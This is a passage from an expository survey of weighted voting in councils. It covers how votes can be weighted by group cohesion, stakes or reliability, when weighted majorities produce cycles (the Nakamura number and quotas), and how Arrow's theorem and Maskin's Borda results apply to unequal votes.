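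One objection to the democracy deficit is that it depends on the size of the council's majority, although only the decision takes effect. Kirsch and Toth reply that if 51% of the public support a proposal and the council passes it unanimously, the other 49% may feel that nobody represents them. In the four-group example, the same set of weights is better whether the criterion is the democracy deficit or the probability that the council contradicts the popular majority. The table shows this probability, with a coin toss settling any tie in the council. In the last column, every level of bias from −1 to 1 is equally likely.

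| Weights | Members vote independently | Separate bias in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (square root) | 19% | 18% |
| 1, 4, 9, 16 (proportional) | 24% | 15% |

With separate biases, the council agrees with the majority more often when the largest group decides alone. But then nobody in the other three groups has any influence, so a designer who wants both agreement with the majority and equal influence for every person has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

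### Estimating cohesion from past votes

Mathematicians have tried to measure how strongly the members of a group vote together, since so much depends on it. Ballesteros, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters*, use the Curie-Weiss model, which physicists developed to explain magnetism. In this model, each voter tends to side with the rest of the group, and the parameter β measures how strongly. The probability of a particular set of votes is proportional to exp(βS²/2n), where S is now the group's margin, so large margins become more likely as β increases. When β is 0, the members vote independently.

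To estimate β, one averages the squared margins of many votes and finds the value for which the model predicts the same average. For β below 1, the prediction for a large group of n people is n/(1 − β). If a group of one million has an average squared margin of four million, or a typical margin of 2,000 votes, β is 0.75. The exact prediction requires a sum whose number of terms grows exponentially with the population. Ballesteros, Naumkin and Toth (2025), in *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure*, avoid this with formulas for large populations, such as the one above. They name councils of states as an application, and the earlier paper also mentions recommendation engines and AI-based decision systems that combine the preferences of many users.

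The weight can be calculated from the estimate of β and the group's size, n. When β is below 1, the best weight is √(2n/(π(1 − β))), so a group with β = 0.75 gets twice the weight of an equally large group whose members vote independently. When β is above 1, the weight is m × n, where m is the largest solution of tanh(βm) = m. With β = 1.5, m is about 0.86, and a group of one million gets a weight of about 859,000. That is about 270 times the weight of a group of 16 million independent voters, which gets 3,200.

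This follows from the goal of matching a referendum, since a million people who agree affect the total more than 16 million whose votes almost cancel out. It is still an uncomfortable rule for a constitution, because it rewards conformity and a government could increase its country's weight by suppressing dissent. It also gives up the veil of ignorance, because the weights depend on how particular populations have voted.

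The model's β is also hard to estimate in practice. If a group of one million usually splits about 52 to 48, its typical margin is 40,000 votes. Many real elections are about this close. The formula for weak influence then puts β at about 0.9994, but the faster method can't distinguish values very close to 1. As long as the groups vote independently of one another, however, the best weight for each group is the average size of its majority, which we can calculate from past results without estimating β.

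### Weights by stakes

So far, every person's vote has counted equally. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue instead that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, so votes should be equal only when the stakes are equal.

A simple calculation supports weighting votes by stakes. Suppose a proposal would reduce one person's well-being by 10 units and raise two others' by 3 units each. With one vote each, it passes by two to one and reduces total well-being by 4. With weights of 10, 3 and 3, it fails by 10 to 6. If each person's weight equals what they stand to gain or lose, the weighted votes for the proposal minus those against it equal the total gain, so weighted majority always chooses the option with the larger total well-being.

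A delegate can only vote yes or no, so a group's weight has to reflect its average net stake, which is the winning side's gains within the group minus the losing side's losses. Kurz and colleagues cite Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson's (2006) result that weights proportional to this stake maximise total welfare. If everyone cares equally about the issue, the net stake is the margin between the group's majority and minority. The weights are then again proportional to the square root of group size when members' preferences are independent, and to group size itself when each group is unanimous.

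Maximising the total may leave the same people on the losing side repeatedly. According to Kurz and colleagues, Koriyama and others (2013) address this by assuming that each further decision that goes a person's way is worth less to them than the last, so a win is worth most to those who rarely get one. The best weights still increase with a group's size, but less than proportionally.

Finding out what the stakes are is harder. People have reason to exaggerate them, and there is no agreed unit for comparing one person's loss with another's. The stakes also change from issue to issue, so a fixed set of weights can be right only on average. Defenders of weighting by stakes can answer that equal weights also rest on a judgment that the stakes are equal, and that rough information is sometimes available, as when a company knows how many shares each shareholder owns. But shares measure money,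 and the same loss can ruin a poor investor and hardly affect a rich one.

### Weights by reliability

Some votes concern a question with a correct answer, such as whether a bridge is safe. Voters share a goal but differ in how likely they are to be right. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely to be correct, that each voter has a known probability p of being right, and that their errors are independent. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that the best rule is a weighted majority in which each voter's weight is log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of being right.

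The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Each yes vote multiplies the odds that yes is correct by that voter's p/(1 − p), and each no vote divides the odds by that voter's p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so yes is the better answer whenever the yes voters' log-odds add up to more than the no voters'.

If three experts are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their log-odds weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, using natural logarithms. The first expert should therefore decide alone, and the group will be right 90% of the time. With equal votes it would be right only 79% of the time. Weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 would do no better than equal votes, because the two weaker experts could still outvote the first. With log-odds weights, it would take six of the weaker experts, all in agreement, to outvote the first. If the three experts are instead right 80%, 70% and 70%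 of the time, their weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85. Any two can then outvote the third, and the group is right 83% of the time, more often than its best member.

A voter who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their yes counts as evidence for no. The formula depends heavily on the voters' errors being independent. If the two weaker experts in the first example rely on the same report and always agree, their two votes contain no more information than one, so their joint weight should be 0.41 instead of 0.81.

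The probabilities can also be hard to know. Forecasters have a record that others can check, but for many political decisions nobody learns what the right answer was, so whoever assigns the probabilities controls the result. Many votes also combine a question of fact with a conflict between people's interests. An engineer may know better than the residents whether a dam will hold, but that gives her no special authority over whether the valley should be flooded. One reply is to separate the two questions, weighting votes on the facts by reliability and votes on what to do by one of the other standards.

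## When do unequal votes produce majority cycles?

Pairwise majorities can form a cycle when there are three or more options, whatever standard a designer uses to set the weights. If one of three groups has more than half the votes, it is a dictator, so the collective ranking is the same as its own and contains no cycle. If all three have less than half, any two outvote the third, so votes of 40, 35 and 25 produce cycles for exactly the same rankings as votes of 1, 1 and 1.

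To count these rankings, suppose that x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. No group can support all three results, because its own preferences would then be cyclic, so each group supports at most two. Each result needs the support of at least two groups, so every group must support exactly two results, and each must oppose a different one. The three rankings are therefore x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y. They can be assigned to the groups in six ways, and the cycle in the opposite direction adds six more. Three groups can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, so 12 of these, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

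### The Nakamura number

With more groups, whether cycles can occur depends on which coalitions can win. The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura found in 1979 that the answer depends on a single number, the Nakamura number, which is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. Suppose groups A, B and C have 40, 35 and 25 votes and the quota is 51. Any two winning coalitions share a member, but no group belongs to all three of the coalitions AB, AC and BC, so the number is three. If some group is a vetoer, it belongs to every winning coalition, and the number is infinite.

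*Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2010) states Nakamura's theorem that every possible profile has an unbeaten option if and only if the number of options is finite and smaller than the Nakamura number. Here, one option beats another if every member of some winning coalition prefers it.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that a cycle cannot have fewer options than the Nakamura number. If m options form a cycle, each option beats the next with the support of a winning coalition. If m is smaller than the Nakamura number, these m coalitions have a member in common. That member would prefer each option to the next all the way round the cycle, which no consistent ranking allows.

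Now suppose that k winning coalitions have no member in common, so every group is missing from at least one of them. We can arrange k options in a circle, with each meant to beat the next, and assign a different coalition to each of these k results. Each group can then rank the options in order around the circle, starting with the loser of a result whose coalition it is missing from. This ranking agrees with every other result, including all those assigned to the group's own coalitions. All k results therefore occur, and the options form a cycle. If there are more than k options, every group can rank the extra ones last.

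Changing the weights is therefore a poor way to prevent cycles. Freixas and Kurz (2017) note in *Bounds for the Nakamura Number* that the number is exactly three whenever every comparison produces a winner and no group has a veto. To see why, take a winning coalition that needs all its members. If one member, A, changes sides, the other side wins. A is the only group in both winning coalitions, and because A has no veto, a third coalition can win without it. The three coalitions have no member in common, so three options can form a cycle.

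If every comparison produces a winner, a vetoer is also a dictator, because it wins even when all the others unite against it. A designer who wants to rule out cycles among three options, however the voters rank them, must therefore either create a dictator or accept that some comparisons will have no winner.

### Quotas as a remedy

A higher quota leaves more comparisons without a winner. Freixas and Kurz show that if the quota is a share q of the total weight, the Nakamura number is at least 1/(1 − q), rounded up to a whole number. Each winning coalition has at least a share q of the weight, so it leaves out at most 1 − q. If r winning coalitions have no member in common, every group is missing from at least one of them, so the shares they leave out add up to at least 1. Then r × (1 − q) is at least 1, and r is at least 1/(1 − q).

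A quota above (m − 1)/m therefore rules out cycles among m options, whatever the weights. The quota must be above two thirds for three options, three quarters for four, and 90% for ten.

The Bundesrat's two-thirds majority, 46 of 69 votes, is one vote too low to rule out cycles among three options. Four German states have six votes, one has five, seven have four and four have three. They could split into three blocs of 23 votes, two of them with 6, 6, 4, 4 and 3 votes and the last with 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3. If the blocs ranked three versions of a law ABC, BCA and CAB, then A would beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A, each by 46 votes to 23.

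If the largest group has a share w of the weight and q + w is below 1, the Nakamura number is also at most 1/(1 − q − w), rounded up. The proof builds winning coalitions one after another, each leaving out groups that all the earlier ones included. Each coalition leaves out groups until removing one more would take it below the quota. No group's share exceeds w, so each coalition leaves out more than 1 − q − w of the weight, until every group has been left out of some coalition. The IMF director with the most votes has 16.47% of them. With a simple majority, both bounds are three, so the three candidates on the shortlist for Managing Director can form a cycle.

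The bounds can differ because a coalition can't leave out part of a group. Freixas and Kurz give an example with a quota of 90 out of 100 votes, where ten groups have nine votes each, four have two and two have one. A winning coalition can leave out at most ten votes, so it can leave out only one of the ten largest groups, and it takes ten coalitions to leave out all of them. None of these can also leave out a group with two votes, so an eleventh is needed, and the Nakamura number is 11 although the lower bound is 10. The lower bound would be exact if the body also had enough members with one vote each and the quota remained the same share of the total.

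For groups with 40, 35 and 25 votes, a quota well below two thirds is enough to prevent a cycle. In the original example, the three majorities had 65, 75 and 60 votes, so the results depend on the quota as follows.

| Quota | x against y | y against z | z against x | Unbeaten options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 60 | x wins | y wins | z wins | none |
| 61 to 65 | x wins | y wins | undecided | x |
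| 66 to 75 | undecided | y wins | undecided | x and y |
| 76 to 100 | undecided | undecided | undecided | x, y and z |

The cycle persists at a quota of 60 but disappears at 61, because A then has a veto and the Nakamura number is infinite. At that quota, no profile can produce a cycle, however many options there are. But the unbeaten option is A's favourite, x, even though groups with 60 votes prefer z to x.

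At higher quotas, more than one option is unbeaten, so the groups need some other way to choose. Often the existing policy stays in place. If x is the existing policy, a quota of 61 keeps it there against the wishes of 60 voters, and a quota of 76 would keep any of the three options in place if it were the existing policy. Defenders of high quotas may consider this reasonable for the sake of stability, especially in a constitution. It is harder to defend if the existing policy is unjust or if the groups have to choose something new, such as a person for a vacant post.

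In two-tier voting, a high quota in the council may not prevent cycles. Suppose each group's members vote separately on every pair of options, and their delegate follows the majority each time. If the members of every group are evenly divided among the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, every delegate votes for x over y, y over z and z over x. The cycle then has unanimous support in the council. The quota works only if each group first settles on a single ranking, so the groups have to resolve their own cycles.

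### Any pattern of results

David McGarvey proved in 1953 that, with enough voters, pairwise majorities can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including cycles. His construction uses two voters for each result. To make x beat y among four options, one voter ranks them x, y, a, b and the other b, a, x, y. They disagree about every pair except x and y, so their votes cancel out on the other pairs and x gets a two-vote lead over y. Repeating this for each of the six pairs takes 12 voters. With m options, m × (m − 1) voters are enough.

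So one can't infer the result of one comparison from the results of all the others. Even if x beats y, y beats z, and all three beat every other option, either x or z can win the vote between them. *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory* (Kalai and Mossel, 2017) calls this "complete indeterminacy".

McGarvey's result assumes that every voter has one vote. Gil Kalai extended it to unequal votes in 2004, provided that no voter has much power. In Kalai (2018), *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games*, the condition is that the largest Shapley-Shubik index, the share of orderings of the voters in which a given voter is pivotal, tends to zero as the number of voters grows. Any pattern of results is then possible in a large enough electorate. The condition holds in two-tier voting if all districts have the same number of people and votes, because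 each of the n voters then has an index of 1/n.

We can see why power matters by giving each voter a ranking drawn at random from McGarvey's list. With four options, the list is meant to produce six pairwise results, and each voter agrees with any given one with probability 7/12. If no voter has much power, even this small lean makes each collective result almost certain to come out as intended, just as a large jury is almost certain to be right if each juror is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Most random draws then produce all six intended results, so at least one profile must produce them.

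This argument fails for the company whose largest shareholder has 400 of 1,000 votes. If the 600 small shareholders lean 7 to 5 towards x, about 350 of them vote for it. Option x then gets about 750 votes if the large shareholder agrees and 350 if not. The large shareholder therefore decides almost every comparison, and its own ranking contains no cycle. A cycle is still possible, because 501 small shareholders can outvote the large one, but that requires much more agreement than 7 to 5.

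In *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals*, Kalai and Lifshitz (2025) show that, for m options, every pattern is possible if no voter's Shapley-Shubik index exceeds e^(−C × √m × log m), where C is a constant. They assume that the rule treats both options in a comparison alike and that additional support never hurts an option. If C were 1, the limit would be about 15% for three options and 0.07% for ten.

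But Kalai and Lifshitz show only that some constant C works, without giving its value, so one can't yet use their result to check a particular council. They also leave open whether the limit is the best possible, so every pattern might still occur when power is much more concentrated. For a simple cycle among three options, the Nakamura number already determines exactly whether one can occur, and a voter can have a large power index without being able to prevent the cycle.

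### How often cycles occur

A possible cycle may still be very unlikely. Calculations of its probability usually start with a model called impartial culture, in which each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the others. With three options, the probability of a cycle is 5.6% for three voters and 8.7% for 101, and it approaches 8.8% as the number of voters grows. More options make a Condorcet winner less likely. In simulations with 25 voters, there was no Condorcet winner in 8% of cases with three options, 24% with five and 48% with ten.

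Unequal weights can lower these figures. Suppose one group has several votes and the others have one each, and the others can outvote it only if they all agree. Under impartial culture with three options, the probabilities of a cycle are as follows.

| Votes | Probability of a cycle | With the same number of equal voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.9% | 7.5% |
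| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.3% | 7.8% |

With 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, a cycle occurs only if all five small groups oppose the large one on one comparison and at least one of them sides with it on each of the other two. Cycles become rarer because the large group decides more of the results by itself. Kalai's survey includes a general theorem that, under impartial culture, a rule that decides each pair separately can make cycles very rare only if it is close to a dictatorship.

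If there are many groups and none has much weight, unequal votes hardly change the probability of a cycle. The three majority margins, for x over y, y over z and z over x, then approximately follow a normal distribution. Any two of them have a correlation of −1/3, because a voter who prefers x to y is more likely to rank z above y than below it. The probability of a cycle is 1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3), or about 8.8%, the same as for equal voters. Kalai cites a theorem by Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz that no rule has a lower probability of a cycle in the limit if it treats the two options alike and every voter's Banzhaf index tends to zero.

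With many large groups, two-tier voting produces cycles more often if delegates follow their group's majority on each pair of options. A delegate casts the same vote whether that majority is large or small, which weakens the correlation between the margins in the council from −0.33 to −0.22. Putting 0.22 into the formula in place of 1/3 gives a cycle probability of about 14.6%. If each group instead sends a single ranking, and all six rankings are equally likely, the probability is 8.8% again.

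However, impartial culture describes real voters poorly. It assumes that society as a whole has no leaning towards any option, which makes close results, and therefore cycles, more likely. In models that place voters and candidates in a space of political positions, cycles are very rare in large electorates. One such model gave the probability of a cycle as 5% for 100 voters, 0.5% for 1,000 and 0.06% for 10,000.

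Majority cycles have also been rare in American elections. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 elections in which voters ranked the candidates. The database behind *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) has 189 elections and only one cycle, in a 2021 election for the Minneapolis City Council. Majorities there preferred Yusra Arab to Cam Gordon, Gordon to Robin Wonsley, and Wonsley to Arab. A second cycle occurred in a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, where one of the three majorities was 11,370 to 11,322.

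Cycles are more common in small groups. Of the 22,309 internet polls that Todd and Volić examined, only 73.6% had a Condorcet winner. Some of the others may have had ties rather than cycles, since a poll with few voters can easily end in a tie. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, counted cycles directly in 10,354 polls. They appeared in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300.

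Kalai retells a story from the game theorist Robert Aumann about a small electorate, the mathematics department of the Hebrew University, which had to choose two new members from four candidates. The chairman complained afterwards that a majority preferred a different pair to the one elected. Aumann replied that a majority also preferred a third pair to the second, a fourth to the third, and the elected pair to the fourth.

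All these counts concern people with one vote each. Counting cycles in councils with weighted votes would require every member's full ranking, but such councils usually record only a yes or a no. Large elections are a poor guide to these councils, because a council with three to 24 voting blocs resembles a small poll more than a city electorate, even if its members represent millions of people. The small internet polls aren't a reliable guide either, because governments negotiate before they vote and may drop a proposal that would start a cycle.

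### Single-peaked preferences

Cycles are rare in large elections partly because voters often judge the candidates on a common scale, such as from left to right. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged on a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. For example, if the options are low, medium and high spending, a voter who favours medium may rank either low or high second.

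The three rankings in a cycle cannot all be single-peaked on the same line, because whichever option is in the middle, one of the three groups ranks it last. In the original example, A ranks z last, B ranks x last and C ranks y last.

With single-peaked preferences, the favourite of the weighted median group wins. This is the group whose votes bring the running total past one half when the groups are counted in order of their favourites from left to right. Suppose A has 40 votes and wants low spending, B has 35 and wants medium, and C has 25 and wants high. The total is 40 after A and 75 after B, so B is the weighted median. Medium beats high by 75 to 25, because A and B prefer it, and it beats low by 60 to 40, because B and C prefer it.

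The same reasoning applies to any number of groups, as long as no comparison ends in an exact tie. The median group's favourite beats any option to its right, because the median group and all the groups to its left prefer it, and together they hold more than half the votes. It beats any option to its left in the same way, with the support of the median group and all the groups to its right. It is therefore the Condorcet winner. The losing options can't form a cycle either. Preferences over the options in such a cycle would still be single-peaked, so one of them would beat all the others, but in a cycle every option loses to another.

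A group's position can then matter more than its weight. If C wants medium spending and B wants high, C's favourite wins even though C has only 25 votes. As long as no group has more than half the votes, the favourite of the middle one of three groups always wins. If A's votes rise to 51, A becomes the weighted median whatever its position, and is therefore a dictator.

Two-tier voting produces no cycles if each delegate takes the position of their group's median member. The result can still go against a majority of all the people, as in Miller's example of five districts.

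Other restrictions on preferences also prevent cycles. Mathematicians call a set of rankings that never produces a cycle a Condorcet domain, and *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (2023) catalogues these sets for up to seven options. They still prevent cycles when votes are unequal, because giving a voter more weight is like adding identical ballots, and a Condorcet domain excludes cycles however many voters hold each ranking. But such sets leave out many possible opinions. With seven options on a fixed line, only 64 of the 5,040 possible rankings are single-peaked.

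A single bloc can create a cycle in a council, whereas a few voters whose rankings don't fit the common scale rarely change the outcome of a large election. In the spending example, suppose C ranks high first, low second and medium last, perhaps because it thinks a half-funded programme is a waste of money. If B prefers high to low, then low beats medium by 65 to 35, medium beats high by 75 to 25, and high beats low by 60 to 40. C's departure from the scale is enough to create this cycle, and its 25 votes have the same effect as 49 would.

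Many decisions involve more than one scale. A budget may set both taxes and defence spending, so each group's favourite is a point on a plane. Simple majority rule then no longer guarantees an unbeaten option, even if each group prefers points closer to its favourite. Joseph Greenberg showed in 1979 that with d dimensions, a quota above d/(d + 1) is enough, given suitable assumptions about the preferences and the range of options. The quota is more than half the votes for one dimension, more than two thirds for two and more than three quarters for three. Greenberg assumed equal votes, but as Freixas and Kurz explain, his result depends on the Nakamura number. Their lower bound on that number therefore extends the result to unequal votes, with the same quotas. Without any restriction on preferences, the necessary quota approaches 100% as the number of options grows, whereas a simple majority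 is enough for any number of options if preferences are single-peaked on one scale.

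## Does Arrow's theorem still apply when votes are unequal?

Single-peaked preferences prevent cycles, but the designer of a voting rule can't count on the groups having them. The economist Kenneth Arrow therefore asked which rules turn every possible set of preferences into a consistent collective ranking. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, state his conditions as follows, allowing ties in the groups' rankings and in the collective one:

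- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every preference profile.
- Transitivity: if the collective preference puts x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, it also puts x at least as high as z.
- Unanimity: if every group strictly prefers x to y, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each group ranks x and y.
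- Non-dictatorship: no group is a dictator.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule for at least two groups and at least three options meets all five conditions.

Arrow's theorem does not assume anonymity, so it still applies when a rule gives one group 40 votes and another a single vote, or ignores some groups altogether. The only equality Arrow required is that no group dictates, which is a much weaker condition than one vote each. Changing the weights therefore avoids the theorem only if it makes one group a dictator. With 40, 35 and 25 votes, pairwise majority violates transitivity, while Borda and plurality violate independence because a third option can change the order of the other two.

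### Why some group must be a dictator

A coalition of groups is decisive if the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever all the coalition's members do, whatever the other groups prefer. Unanimity makes the coalition of all groups decisive. The proof shows that every decisive coalition of two or more groups contains a smaller decisive coalition, so repeating this step leaves a single decisive group.

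Suppose A and B together are decisive, and take the profile from the original example, in which A ranks x, y, z, B ranks y, z, x and C ranks z, x, y. A and B both prefer y to z, so the combined ranking must put y above z. If it also puts x above z, A has prevailed alone, because B and C both prefer z to x. If it doesn't, it must put y above x, and B has prevailed alone, because A and C both prefer x to y. By independence, the group that prevailed does so on the same pair in every profile in which the other two groups both oppose it on that pair.

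Suppose the group is A, which prevails on x against z. Let A rank x above z and z above y, and let B and C put z above both x and y. Then the combined ranking puts x above z because A prevails, and z above y because everyone agrees, so by transitivity it puts x above y. This holds however B and C rank x against y. By independence, the position of z doesn't matter either, so the combined ranking puts x above y whenever A does. The same argument with the options in other positions covers the remaining pairs, so A is a dictator.

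With more groups, we divide a decisive coalition into two parts, give one part A's ranking and the other B's, and give everyone outside the coalition C's ranking. The argument doesn't use the number of votes each group has. Under weighted majority with 40, 35 and 25 votes, any two groups are decisive but no single group is, so the rule has to violate one of the conditions. It violates transitivity in this profile.

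Livson and Prokopenko prove the theorem by assuming every condition except transitivity and constructing a profile that violates it. They show that some profile produces a loop through all the options, however many there are. Their definition of a loop allows ties as long as at least one step is strict, so a loop can still contain an unbeaten option.

### Weaker demands on the collective ranking

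A council that only has to choose one option may not need a full ranking. Suppose three groups have 2, 1 and 1 votes, and one option beats another if it gets more than half of them, so that 2 to 2 is a tie. The first group is a vetoer, so the Nakamura number is infinite and no profile produces a cycle. But the collective preference is not always transitive:

| Group | Votes | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
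| 1 | 2 | x, y, z |
| 2 | 1 | z, x, y |
| 3 | 1 | y, z, x |

Option x beats y by 3 to 1, and y beats z by 3 to 1, but x and z tie. The council can choose x, which nothing beats, although it can't say that x is better than z.

An intermediate requirement is that strict preferences be transitive, while ties need not be. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that any rule that meets this requirement and Arrow's conditions of universal domain, unanimity and independence must have an oligarchy, which is a set of groups that decides everything when its members agree, and in which each member can block any result it opposes.

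The table shows why. Group 1 can win with either group 2 or group 3. If x beats y and y beats z, transitivity requires x to beat z, but only group 1 prefers x to z. So whenever two coalitions can each win, the groups that belong to both must be able to win by themselves. Applying this repeatedly leaves a smallest winning coalition, which every other winning coalition contains, and its members form the oligarchy. The oligarchy includes every group under a unanimity rule and only one under a dictatorship. With 3, 3 and 1 votes and a quota of 6, it consists of the two large groups.

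In 1972, Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein added positive responsiveness, the condition that a tie breaks when a group changes its vote in favour of one option. If two members of an oligarchy disagree, each blocks the other, and a third group can't break the tie by changing sides. This violates the condition, so with three or more groups, the oligarchy can have only one member, a dictator. Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein also showed that if the rule only has to avoid cycles, it must still have a vetoer when there are at least four groups.

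Their result depends on positive responsiveness. If ten groups have one vote each and the quota is 7, three options can't form a cycle and no group has a veto. But this rule violates positive responsiveness, because a 5–5 tie remains a tie after one group changes sides. So a council that gives up full transitivity can replace the dictator with a group that has only a veto, and it can avoid the veto too if it accepts more undecided comparisons.

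### Rules that are almost always transitive

Arrow's theorem has a quantitative version that matters even if a designer would accept rare cycles. Under impartial culture, a rule that satisfies unanimity and independence can make cycles very rare only if it is close to a dictatorship, meaning that its results almost always match the preferences of one particular voter. Kalai credits this theorem to his own work from 2002 and papers by Elchanan Mossel and Nathan Keller from 2012.

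The simplest case has three options and a rule that treats them alike and never produces a tie. We assign +1 if x beats y and −1 if y beats x, and do the same for y against z and for z against x. A cycle occurs when the three numbers are equal. Multiplying each pair of numbers gives three products, which add up to 3 if there is a cycle and −1 otherwise. If each product is c on average, the probability of a cycle is therefore (1 + 3c)/4.

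This is zero only when c is −1/3, as it is for a single voter, whose ranking never contains a cycle. For majority rule with many voters, c is about −0.216, which gives the familiar 8.8%.

Kalai's proof splits the collective result into parts that depend on one voter, on two voters together, on three, and so on. A part that depends on k voters contributes to c in proportion to (−1/3)ᵏ, which is −1/3 for one voter, +1/9 for two and −1/27 for three. So c can be close to −1/3 only if almost the whole result comes from parts that depend on one voter each. The result is always +1 or −1, but a sum of several such parts would sometimes take other values, so one voter's part must account for nearly all of it.

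Unequal votes produce this pattern too. When six groups have 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, cycles are rare, but the large group wins 31 of every 32 comparisons because it loses only when all five small groups oppose it.

The assumption of impartial culture limits what we can conclude about real councils. If most voters judge the options on a common scale, majority rule can give a transitive result almost every time, even when no voter is close to being a dictator.

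### Counting how far apart two options are ranked

Many theorists instead relax independence, the one Arrow condition that most voting rules in use violate. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that independence is useful because it prevents candidates from spoiling an election by splitting the vote, but harmful because it stops a rule from considering how strongly people prefer one option to another.

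His example of vote splitting comes from the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank the candidates Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 35% rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25% rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters move Rubio to last place, Kasich wins with 60%, even though no voter has changed how they rank Kasich and Trump relative to each other.

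Maskin's modified condition still forbids this. It requires the collective ranking of x and y to stay the same as long as every voter keeps them in the same order, with the same number of options between them. Rubio's supporters never had Rubio between Kasich and Trump, so the collective ranking of those two must not change.

Maskin's modified condition allows the result between two options to change when a third option moves into or out of the gap between them. Suppose a group with 45 votes ranks x, z, y and a group with 55 votes ranks y, x, z. Under Borda, x beats y by 145 points to 110. If the smaller group moves z to last place, y gains 45 points and wins by 155 to 145. This reversal violates Arrow's condition, but Maskin's allows it because z was between x and y in the smaller group's original ranking.

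Maskin's defence is that the position of z contains information about the strength of a voter's preference between x and y. Suppose a voter's three options are worth 10, 6 and 0 to them, and an observer does not know which option has which value. If z lies between x and y, the difference between x and y is 10, and otherwise it is 4 or 6. Maskin shows that, for any values, the expected difference is larger when z is in between, as long as every assignment of the values to the options is equally likely. He adds that this is the only comparison of a voter's intensities that an observer can make without knowing more.

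The assumption is reasonable for a constitution, because the people writing it don't know what future votes will be about, but it is weaker for a particular vote. If z is a slightly altered version of y, its place between x and y is little evidence of how strong anyone's preference between x and y is.

Arrow's impossibility no longer holds under the modified condition. Maskin assumes a continuum of voters and proves that the Borda rule is the only continuous rule that satisfies universal domain, the modified condition, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and ranking consistency. Ranking consistency requires that if separate parts of the electorate would each produce the same collective ranking without ties, the option at the top of that ranking also comes top in the whole electorate. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025)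 extends the result to finitely many voters by requiring that the rule not be overly sensitive to small changes in voters' preferences.

The core of Maskin's proof uses the cycle again. Suppose a third of the voters hold each of the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy. If the result placed x above y, relabelling the options and exchanging the voters would also put y above z and z above x. No ranking allows all three, so x and y must tie. If the share of voters with yzx rises above a third, positive responsiveness puts y ahead of x, and if it falls below a third, x is ahead. Borda gives the same result, because a voter with yzx puts y two places above x, which offsets two voters who put x one place above y.

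Groups with unequal votes can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result this way. In a weighted Borda count, x's lead over y is the sum of w × d over all the groups, where w is a group's weight and d is the number of places by which it ranks x above y (negative if y is higher). The number d depends only on the order of x and y and on how many options lie between them, so the rule satisfies the modified condition. Maskin notes that weighted Borda violates only one of his conditions, anonymity, which a body with unequal votes gives up on purpose. But his theorem doesn't show that weighted Borda is the only rule that satisfies the other conditions.

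Ranking consistency also matters, even though it is a mild condition. Maskin describes a rule by the mathematician Gabriel Gendler that, for three options, satisfies all the conditions except ranking consistency. The six possible rankings form two cycles, (xyz, yzx, zxy) and (xzy, zyx, yxz). Gendler's rule is equivalent to a Borda count in which each voter's weight is 6 plus the share of the electorate whose rankings are in the same cycle as that voter's.

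Suppose 70% of voters belong to one cycle and give x a lead of 20 points per 100 people in the electorate, while the other 30% give y a lead of 21. Borda puts y ahead by one point. Gendler's rule multiplies the first group's lead by 6.7 and the second's by 6.3, which puts x ahead by 134 to 132.3. The rule is anonymous, yet it gives more weight to people whose rankings fit a common pattern. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs further rules for three options that are far from Borda, even with full anonymity and no restriction on the rankings.

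### Constituencies of equal size

Some electoral systems treat all individual voters alike but not all sets of voters. With 15 voters in five districts of three, any two voters can change places without changing the election result, if their districts change places too. But two voters in the same district can decide its result, while two in different districts may not decide any district's result. *Condorcet cycle elections with influential voting blocs* (Gendler, 2024) calls this weaker equality transitive anonymity, and asks whether it allows rules other than Borda when there are three options and every voter holds one of the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy.

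The answer depends on whether the number of voters is a multiple of three. If it is, the only rules that satisfy the modified condition, neutrality and transitive anonymity are Borda rules with equal weights, a reversed Borda rule, and a rule that always declares a tie. With 15 voters, the district boundaries therefore can't affect the result. Gendler adapts Kalai's method to the profiles in which equal numbers of voters hold each ranking. If the rule never declared a tie in these profiles, at least 5/32 of them would produce a cycle. He shows that the rule must declare a tie in all of them, and derives the Borda result from this.

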